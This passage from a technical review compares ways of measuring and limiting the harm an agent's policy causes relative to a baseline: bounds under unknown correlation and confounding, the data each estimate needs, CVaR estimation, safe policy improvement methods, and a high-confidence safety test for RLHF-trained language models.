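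The next table shows how much caution each assumption adds in the two-normals example. It gives the smallest average gain, in standard deviations, at which an agent would leave the baseline if β = 1.

| Assumption | Harm-rate penalty | Harm-value penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| ρ = 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| ρ = −1 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Worst case over all joint distributions | 0.72 | 0.55 |

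The harm-rate penalty requires a gain of 0.72 in the worst case, but lowering ρ from 0 to −1 raises the required gain only from 0.39 to 0.42. A designer who varied ρ this way might wrongly conclude that the unknown correlation hardly matters. For the harm-value penalty, varying ρ from −1 to 1 covers the whole range.

A cautious designer can therefore use the Makarov limit for the harm rate directly. The agent must then learn the best cut-off for each state, which Kallus describes as more complicated than the binary case. An error in the cut-off makes the limit looser but not invalid.

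Subject knowledge can also narrow the limits by ruling out some combinations of outcomes. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) does this for the effect of smoking on infant birth weight. For one group of women, the Makarov bounds put the median effect between 0 and 764 grams, and the added restrictions narrowed this to between 0 and 299 grams. The simplest restriction, that an action never makes anyone worse off, can't be used to measure harm because it assumes that no harm occurs.

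### Assuming that the correlation isn't negative

For good-or-bad outcomes, Wu and colleagues express the harm rate in terms of the correlation:

harm rate = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√[p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)].

With recovery rates of 50% and 80%, the harm rate is 0.1 − 0.2ρ. It must be between 0 and 20%, so ρ must be between −0.5 and 0.5. Assuming that ρ is at least zero therefore halves the highest possible harm rate, from 20% to 10%.

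Wu and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because a patient in good general health is likely to do well under either action. That is often reasonable, but some treatments could violate the assumption. A blood thinner, for example, might help patients prone to clots and hurt those prone to bleeding. If the two groups hardly overlap, patients who do well without the drug would tend to do badly with it. The assumption is therefore least reliable for treatments that help some patients and hurt others, which are the treatments a harm penalty is meant to address.

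They also propose a compromise between this assumption and the worst case. It calculates the highest possible harm rate for each patient's features, then lowers the largest 10% of these figures, which belong to the patients who might be in most danger, to the value at the 90th percentile. They say the true harm rate then stays within the cap with at least 90% probability, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the highest possible harm rate is 2% for nine-tenths of patients and 40% for the rest. The method would use 2% for everyone and accept treating them all under a 2% cap, although the overall harm rate could be as high as 5.8%.

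In simulations by Wu and colleagues, where the true harm rate is known, a rule based on average effects harmed about 15% of patients. Methods that capped harm at 5% reduced this to around 5%, while the share of good outcomes fell from 0.56 to 0.52. When a hidden factor made the two outcomes positively correlated, assuming a correlation of at least 0.1 gave the best results, with more good outcomes and harm still below the cap. When the outcomes were independent, the same assumption harmed slightly more than 5% of patients.

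### Minimising the worst-case regret

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) makes no assumption about the correlation. It gives a death caused by treatment a different weight from a death that treatment could have prevented. If the ratio of the two weights is 1 + β, this objective is the same as a harm penalty with weight β. The paper then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, and which policy that is depends on what the loss is measured against.

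One baseline for comparison is never treating anyone. The agent then treats a group only if treatment is better than no treatment even at the highest possible harm rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this approach overly cautious because it withholds treatment in many cases where someone who knew the true harm rate would give it.

An alternative is to measure the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best choice someone could make if they knew the harm rate. Regret from treating a group is greatest if the harm rate is at its upper limit, and regret from not treating it is greatest if the harm rate is at its lower limit. Balancing the two means acting as if the harm rate were halfway between the limits, provided that treatment costs nothing and the policy isn't restricted to a simple form.

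The table compares these approaches for the treatment that raises recovery from 50% to 80%.

| Approach | Harm rate used | Agent treats if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Assume ρ is at least 0.1 | 8% | 3.75 |
| Assume ρ is at least 0 | 10% | 3 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 10% | 3 |
| Assume the worst case | 20% | 1.5 |

The two middle rows agree only because half the patients recover without treatment. If 30% did, the regret approach would use a harm rate of 10%, but the rate would be at most 6% under the assumption of a non-negative correlation.

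Ben-Michael and colleagues applied both comparisons to the heart catheterisation records that Wu and colleagues also used. One set of rules depended only on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. With equal weights on harm and benefit, the rule assigned the procedure to patients who had no such order and whose estimated chance of survival was below 50%. When harm was weighted twice as heavily as benefit (β = 1), the comparison with never treating produced a rule that assigned the procedure to nobody, while the regret approach still assigned it to some patients with a low chance of survival.

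Even with good data, large uncertainty remains. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that a policy that treats almost everyone could harm up to 30% of patients, and one that treats almost nobody could fail to save up to 25%.

### Learning from more than one experiment

*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (Wu and Mao, 2025) combines several experiments to try to identify the joint distribution itself. Richens and colleagues' two treatments illustrate why a second experiment could help. Suppose another hospital has sicker patients, of whom only 20% survive untreated. Suppose also that each treatment saves the same share of those who would have died, and kills the same share of those who would have lived, as it did before.

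| | Survival, first hospital | Survival, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 20% |
| Treatment 1 (harms nobody) | 80% | 68% |
| Treatment 2 (kills 20% of those who would have lived) | 80% | 80% |

The first hospital's trial can't tell the treatments apart, but the two trials together can. In general, let k be the share of would-be survivors whom a treatment kills and g the share of the others whom it saves. Then

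p₁ = (1 − k)p₀ + g(1 − p₀).

Two hospitals with different values of p₀ give two equations, which are enough to find k and g. The harm rate in each hospital is then kp₀.

The calculation fails if k or g differs between hospitals, which is quite possible when one has sicker patients. A third hospital would partly check this, because all three results should fit the same k and g. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) pursues the same goal with one study. Kallus's theorem implies that any method that does this must add an assumption to the data, except where an outcome is certain.

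### Hidden confounding

In the cases so far, the data show the distribution of outcomes under each action, but records of ordinary decisions may not. If doctors choose surgery for patients who look frail, and the records don't mention frailty, surgery will appear more harmful than it is. It will appear safer than it is if they choose it for robust patients. A hidden factor that affects both the choice of action and the outcome is called an unmeasured confounder.

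Confounding distorts both the estimated harm rate and the estimated harm value. Suppose that, in the two-normals example with ρ = 0, it makes the action's average advantage look like 1.5 when it is really 1. The estimated harm rate is then 14% instead of 24%, and the estimated harm value is 0.10 instead of 0.20. Varying ρ wouldn't reveal the error.

A designer who makes no assumption about confounding gets much wider limits on the harm rate. Suppose half the patients in a set of records had the treatment, and 80% of them recovered, compared with 50% of the untreated. The treatment may have harmed every treated patient who didn't recover, which is 10% of all patients. It might also have harmed every untreated patient who recovered, had they been given it, which is another 25%. The harm rate of treating everyone is between 0 and 35%, compared with 0 to 20% if the same figures came from a trial,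 and even the average effect could be negative.

With graded outcomes, the harm value is harder to bound than the harm rate, because the records don't limit how badly untreated patients would have done if treated. Unless the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, the harm value could be arbitrarily large, whereas the harm rate cannot exceed 1. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that Makarov-type bounds still exist when treatments are confounded, but warns that they may be too wide to be informative.

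Li and colleagues assume no unmeasured confounding and acknowledge that data can't verify this. They leave the task of finding limits on the harm rate without that assumption to future work. Wu and colleagues and Ben-Michael and colleagues make the same assumption about the heart catheterisation records, but their results are hard to reconcile. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the procedure lowers 30-day survival by 4.5 percentage points on average, yet Wu and colleagues' average-based rule would give it to 75% of patients. Both could be right if the procedure helps most groups slightly and hurts the others badly. It seems more likely that the two statistical models give different average effects. If so, refining the assumption about ρ would help little.

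### When a designer can see both outcomes

In a simulator, a designer can replay the same random events under both actions, as Vaskov and colleagues did with their vehicles. Each pair of runs gives the shortfall directly, and the harm rate and harm value are averages over the pairs.

Replaying works only if both runs have the same random events. The designer has to attach each random number to an event, such as the friction of a particular patch of road, rather than to a place in a sequence. Otherwise, braking one step earlier could change which number each event gets, and the two runs would differ in their random events as well as in the action.

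A simulator also can't supply knowledge that its builders lacked. Suppose they fit one to the trial with two normal outcomes. They could give each patient a single random number that applies under both actions, or draw a new one for each action. Both versions reproduce the trial's results perfectly, but the first gives a harm rate of zero and the second gives 24%. Replaying is therefore more trustworthy for vehicles than for patients, because the shared factors for vehicles are physical facts such as friction and wheelbase.

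### Using a fixed threshold instead

The problem also disappears if the designer replaces the counterfactual baseline with a fixed threshold. In the two-normals example, 50% of patients score below 0 under the baseline and 16% under the action. A trial can measure both figures because each depends on the outcomes of only one action. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work on treatment rules avoided the problem similarly, by defining risk as adverse events and recording them as a separate outcome. Limits on expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget and on the CVaR of cost also avoid the problem.

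A fixed threshold doesn't distinguish harm the agent causes from harm that would have happened anyway. The treatment in the earlier CVaR example, which cuts deaths from 20% to 10% without harming anybody, would still break a 5% limit on deaths.

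## How much data each estimate needs

If a designer can observe harm directly, for example by replaying each case in a simulator under both actions, the joint distribution is no longer an obstacle. An estimate from a limited number of cases can still be wrong, however. The number of cases needed depends on whether the designer wants to estimate how often harm occurs, how large it is on average or how bad the worst cases are.

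### Counting cases and averaging losses

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the average of n independent cases is likely to be from the true average. If every value lies between 0 and B, then

P(error larger than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / B²).

For the harm rate, each case counts as 0 or 1, so B is 1 however large the losses are. Estimating the harm rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 4,612 cases. For the harm value, B is the largest possible shortfall. If B is 10 points, estimating the harm value to within 0.02 points takes B² = 100 times as many cases, or about 461,000.

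This comparison is a little unfair, because an error of 0.02 is a stricter standard on a ten-point scale than on a rate between 0 and 1. The agent's choices depend on the error in the whole penalty, which is the weight β times the error in the estimate. Suppose harms average m when they occur, and the largest possible harm is B. The designer can make the two penalties equal by setting the weight on the harm rate to m times the weight on the harm value. Estimating the harm value then takes (B/m)² times as many cases as estimating the harm rate, for the same error in the penalty. If every harm is as large as possible, the two estimates take the same number of cases. If the largest possible harm is 100 times the mean, the harm value takes 10,000 times as many.

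Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for the worst-case distribution, and most distributions need fewer cases. When harm is rare, estimating the harm value to a given percentage accuracy takes about 1 + c² times as many cases as estimating the harm rate, where c is the standard deviation of the losses among harmed cases divided by their mean. That is twice as many cases if c is 1 and ten times as many if c is 3. However, the designer has to know c to use this ratio, and a single catastrophe missing from the sample could make the estimate of c badly wrong.

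If losses have no upper limit, no number of cases is enough. Suppose one case in 10,000 loses a million points and the rest lose nothing. The harm value is 100, but a sample of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including no losses and giving an estimate of zero. If the loss were a billion points, the harm value would be 100,000 and the estimate would still probably be zero.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every outcome lies between −M and M. Since the harm rate can't exceed 1, the size of the outcome minus the penalty is at most M + β. The harm value can be as large as 2M, so penalising it instead would raise the limit to M + 2βM. If M is 10 and harm averages 2 when it occurs, a weight of 10 on the harm rate is equivalent to a weight of 5 on the harm value, but the first gives a limit of 20 and the second a limit of 110.

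Their formula for normally distributed outcomes also needs less data. It calculates the harm value from the average and spread of outcomes, so the sample doesn't have to contain any large losses. But if large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, the estimate will be too low, and this may be hard to detect from ordinary outcomes.

An agent also needs an estimate for every state, not just one for the whole population. Li and colleagues cite a standard result on how fast the largest error across states can shrink. With N individuals and p features describing the state, it shrinks in proportion to (log N / N) raised to the power s/(2s + p), where s measures how smoothly harm varies with the features. If s is 2 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes about 6 times as many individuals when there is one feature and 128 times as many when there are ten.

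### When no harm has occurred yet

A simpler calculation than Hoeffding's works for rare harm. If the true harm rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no harm in n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299, so a designer who sees 299 cases without harm can claim, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 1%. If one case shows harm, the same claim requires 473 cases in total. Claiming a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence requires 2,995 cases without harm.

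The 299 cases give no information about how bad the first harm would be. They are consistent with a 0.9% chance of losing either one point or 10,000 points. To put an upper limit on the harm value, the designer has to multiply the upper limit on the harm rate by the largest possible loss, B. If nobody can lose more than 100 points, 299 cases without harm show only that the harm value is below 1 point. Lowering that limit to 0.1 points takes 2,995 such cases. As long as no harm occurs, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to B, not B².

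These numbers apply to one action in one group of patients. With 50 groups, the designer needs 299 cases in each, or 14,950 in total. Each claim still has a 5% chance of error, so some of the 50 could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 50 at once, the designer can require 99.9% confidence in each, which takes 688 cases per group, or 34,400 in total.

### The worst one case in a hundred

The usual estimate of CVaR for the worst 1% is the average of the largest 1% of observed losses. With a sample of 1,000 cases, that average uses only ten losses. If losses in the tail have a standard deviation of 50 points, the estimate's standard error is at least 16 points.

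Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, work out how quickly this estimate improves. They first consider light-tailed losses, for which the probability of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as the size grows. For errors that are not too large, they prove that

P(error larger than ε) ≤ 6 exp[−cnε²q² / (2(σ² + v²))],

where q is the fraction of worst cases, v is the value at risk, σ describes the spread of losses and c depends on the distribution. Because q is squared, moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% requires 25 times as many cases for the same guarantee. In practice the increase may be closer to fivefold, because an ordinary large-sample calculation gives 1/q when losses beyond the two thresholds are equally spread out. Without knowing c, the designer can't turn the bound into a definite number of cases.

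With heavy tails, extreme losses are more common and can dominate the average. Prashanth and colleagues handle them by discarding observations above a cut-off that rises slowly as data accumulate. They assume a known limit on the average of the loss raised to some power r, with r above 1 and at most 2. The exponent in the bound is then proportional to

n(qε)^(r/(r − 1)).

If r is 2, halving the error takes four times as many cases, as with light tails. If we can safely assume only r = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many, and moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% takes 125 times as many. At r = 1.2, halving the error takes 64 times as many.

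Both results assume that losses vary continuously, but the shortfall doesn't, because it is zero in every unharmed case. When the harm rate is below q, though, CVaR is the harm value divided by q, so an error of 0.1 points in the harm value becomes an error of 10 points in the CVaR for the worst 1%.

A designer who only wants to find the action with the lowest CVaR can save data by testing all the actions equally, dropping the one that looks worst, and repeating this until one is left. Prashanth and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the wrong action falls exponentially with the number of trials. But this method requires trying dangerous actions repeatedly, so it is more suitable for simulators than for patients.

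### Small effects and errors of measurement

When many effects are close to zero, measurement error can distort the harm rate much more than the harm value. Suppose a new drug makes every patient 0.01 points better off, and the measured difference between the two outcomes has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The true harm rate is zero, but 31% of patients will appear worse off. The estimated harm value is also too high, but only by 0.004 points. With β = 5 for both penalties, the error adds 1.5 points to the harm-rate penalty and 0.02 points to the harm-value penalty.

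More patients wouldn't help, because each measurement would still have the same error. The harm value is less sensitive to these errors than the harm rate. An error of e in one patient's measured difference can change that patient's shortfall by at most e, so the error in the harm value can't exceed the average size of the measurement errors. The harm rate has no such limit, because even a very small error can make a tiny gain look like a loss.

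If the errors average zero for every patient, they can only raise the expected harm value, which makes the agent too cautious, but they can push the harm rate either way. If the drug instead made everyone 0.01 points worse off, the true harm rate would be 100% but the measured rate would be 69%, so the drug would look safer than it is.

Errors in estimated averages have a similar effect when the designer uses the normal formula. An error in Δ, the action's average advantage, changes the estimated harm value by at most the size of the error, but can change the estimated harm rate by up to 0.4/s times the error. With s = 0.02 and a true Δ of zero, overestimating Δ by 0.01 lowers the estimated harm rate from 50% to 31%. If the designer counts only losses above a margin, the same problem occurs in cases near the margin instead.

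### Learning from a 0-or-1 signal

As with Vaskov and colleagues' truck, a signal that is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise often can't show an agent which small changes to its policy reduce harm. Suppose patients need at least 50 mg of a drug to do as well as under standard care, and their outcome falls by one point for each milligram below that. An agent that currently gives 10 mg tries doses a few milligrams higher and lower. All of these doses are harmful, so the signal is always 1 and gives the agent no reason to prefer a higher dose. A graded signal equal to the shortfall is 40 at 10 mg and 35 at 15 mg, so the agent can tell that it should increase the dose.

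Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers may usually limit a cumulative cost because no formula for the gradient of a safety probability was readily available before their work.

Rare harm makes learning harder still. If 1% of attempts cause harm, 37% of batches of 100 attempts contain no harm, and the agent learns nothing from those batches about which attempts were nearly harmful. Penalising the size of the shortfall doesn't solve this, because the shortfall is also zero whenever no harm occurs. To learn from near misses, the agent needs a signal that varies even when it stays safe, such as its distance from an obstacle.

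A graded signal can also be harder to learn from when losses vary enormously. If one attempt in a batch loses 1,000 points and the others lose less than one, the update depends almost entirely on that attempt. Designers can cap each loss to keep training stable, but the agent then can't distinguish between losses above the cap.

None of this applies directly to Li and colleagues' agent, which learns from an estimated harm rate for each state. Each patient is either harmed or not, but the rate already varies gradually, for example from 0.31 to 0.32.

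### Three limits on having a worse average

Some older methods test whether a new policy's average outcome is worse than the baseline's. The uncertainty comes from limited data about the environment, so a policy that passes these tests may still harm many individuals. Even so, the methods differ from one another in much the same way as the harm rate differs from the harm value.

Suppose a designer can't tell which of two environments is the real one. The table gives the average outcome of the baseline and two new policies in each environment.

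| | Baseline | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 (96% probability) | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Environment 2 (4% probability) | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

A rule that allows a 5% chance of being worse than the baseline permits policy B, and would still permit it if B scored −1,000 in environment 2. A rule that allows a policy to be at most 1 point worse than the baseline in either environment also permits B, but would not if B scored −1,000. A designer who maximises the smallest advantage over the baseline chooses policy A, which is at least 0.5 points better in both environments.

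### Limiting the chance of a worse policy

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, limit the chance. The user chooses a minimum average, such as the current policy's, and a probability δ. The algorithm then has at most a probability δ of returning a policy whose true average is below the minimum. It works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
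2. Use the training set to find the policy with the highest predicted average among those likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence limit on that policy's average.
4. Return the policy if the limit is at or above the minimum, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The test set has to be separate from the data used to search for a policy. If the designer tested two policies on the same records and accepted either one that passed, the chance of a mistake could be as high as 2δ, and a real search considers far more than two policies.

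The records come from other policies, so the algorithm weights each one by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions. These weights can be very large. If a record has ten actions, each with a probability of 0.9 under the new policy and 0.5 under the old one, its weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A return between 0 and 1 can then reach 357 after weighting. The number of records required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of this range, so the designer would need about 127,000 times as many.

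Thomas and colleagues use a different inequality, which reduces the influence of very large values, and compare it with two approximate methods. In 100,000 simulated trials with an allowed error rate of 5%, the inequality produced no errors, so it was much stricter than necessary. A t-test, which assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, had an error rate below 5% with small samples, but the rate approached 5% as the samples grew. A bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the data, had an error rate near 5% at all sample sizes. The approximate methods can therefore be used to accept improvements with less data, but neither guarantees that the error rate stays within the allowed limit.

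The risk of error also grows each time a designer repeats the procedure. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the upper limit on the chance of at least one error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 5%, that chance is at most 50% over ten rounds.

Later researchers applied similar rules to physical systems. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces the current driving policy only when a lower confidence limit on the candidate's average exceeds the current policy's estimated average. The estimate for the current policy may be too low, in which case a candidate can pass without being better. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024) updates a robot's policy when the probability of improvement is high enough, for example 90%, and otherwise collects more information. In its illustration, an update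 with a large but uncertain expected gain is more likely to be an improvement than one with a smaller, more certain gain.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) design SPIBB to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the new policy's average return is no more than a tolerated amount ζ below the baseline's.

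SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does. Suppose the baseline chooses surgery for 50% of patients in some state, medication for 30% and a rare drug for 20%, and only the drug's count is below the threshold. The new policy keeps giving the drug to 20% of patients and gives the other 80% whichever of surgery or medication looks better. A variant lets the new policy use the drug less often than the baseline does, but not more often. The variant has no proof of safety, but it was safer than the original in Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

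The theoretical threshold is enormous. If every state and action has at least

8V² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × log(2SA × 2ˢ / δ)

records, the best policy according to the data satisfies the guarantee. Here V is the largest possible return, S (also the power of 2) is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Laroche and colleagues' test environment includes a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and γ = 0.95. If V is 1, ζ is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the formula requires about 8.2 million records for each move from each square. Halving the tolerated loss would quadruple this.

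SPIBB can use a lower threshold because it copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, but lowering the threshold weakens its guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which extends the method, uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments. On the grid above, that threshold would allow a loss of about 181 points minus the estimated improvement under SPIBB's guarantee, although returns can't differ by more than 2. The proof therefore gives no protection there, and the support for the method comes from experiments.

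For those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated an unusually large number of datasets, 100,000 per environment. They trained policies on each one and reported both the mean result and the average of the worst 1%. That average comes from 1,000 runs, so it is much more reliable than the tail estimates from 20 or 100 episodes in the earlier section on severe harm. But it measures how badly training can go with an unlucky dataset, not how badly an individual patient can fare under the policy.

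The original method also requires the designer to know the baseline policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for a version that estimates that policy from the records. A hospital would have to do this if it had never written down how its doctors choose treatments.

### Limiting the size of the loss

Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow's robust baseline regret method, which predates SPIBB, concentrates on the amount. It considers every environment that is reasonably consistent with the data and chooses the policy that maximises

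the minimum, over those environments, of (new policy's average − baseline's average).

The baseline scores zero by this measure, so the best policy scores at least zero, which means it does at least as well as the baseline in every environment considered. Comparing the two policies within the same environment matters. In the table above, policy A beats the baseline in both environments, even though A's lowest average (2.5) is below the baseline's highest (5).

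Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all large problems. Laroche and colleagues criticise the approximate version because it assumes no error in the transition probabilities under the baseline and depends on a safety test that always failed in their experiments. They left the approximate version out of their comparison, so their results don't show whether SPIBB performs better. The method's error bound would also have been useless in those experiments, because with so little data it allowed any transition probabilities.

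*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a recent attempt to make this kind of worst-case calculation practical. Its method draws a finite set of possible environment models and requires each new policy to keep its average cost within a fixed limit in all of them. If one of the models is close enough to the real environment, the policy will be safe there too. The agent must also start with a policy known to be safe under every model it initially considers possible.

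The number of models needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. With illustrative values for the other quantities in the formula, four variables require about 66,000 models and eight require about 1.5 billion. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers, just as SPIBB's proof doesn't cover its low thresholds.

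### Testing a language model's average cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the train-then-test approach to language models. Like Safe RLHF, it limits the average harmfulness cost, but it adds a safety test on separate prompts.

During training, the average cost plus a safety margin has to stay at or below a limit τ. The margin makes the language model more likely to pass the later test. For the test, the method calculates

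average cost + t × (standard deviation of cost) / √(number of test prompts),

where t depends on the confidence required. It returns the language model if this upper limit is no higher than τ, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the test adds about 0.10 to the average cost. If costs could range from −20 to 20, Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, would add 0.68.

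One experiment used a τ of 0 and allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on samples of 1,000 prompts produced 30 models, all of which met the limit on a large separate dataset. By the calculation for rare harm, zero failures in 30 independent trials shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, which is barely enough to support the 10% claim. But these trials weren't fully independent, because they reused the same data. All 30 models also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would have caught an unsafe one.

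Another experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for testing. It compared the method with Safe RLHF under five limits, with one trial for each.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues' method met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

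The new method did better at the two strictest limits, but one trial at each is too few to estimate a failure rate. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 other prompts, it judged the new method's answer more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that nothing in the training makes a cost of zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on judgements of which answer is more harmful, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF also uses. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all these comparisons unchanged. The test can therefore show that the average cost is below zero, but not that people would consider the answers safe. The printed algorithm also compares the upper limit with zero instead of τ, which would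 make the test too lenient whenever τ is negative, though this may be a misprint.

Even if zero were the right boundary, the guarantee would cover only the average cost. Between 1% and 3% of the new method's answers were still unsafe according to the cost model's scores. A designer could instead use the same 4,000 prompts to put an upper bound on the share of unsafe answers. Because a share lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.7 percentage points to the measured share at 90% confidence, whatever the range of costs. If 1% of the test answers were unsafe, the designer could claim a rate below 2.7%, but that bound would not show how harmful the unsafe answers were.

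Both kinds of test rely on users sending prompts like those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. A larger sample of the original prompts would not show how the model responds to the rephrased ones.
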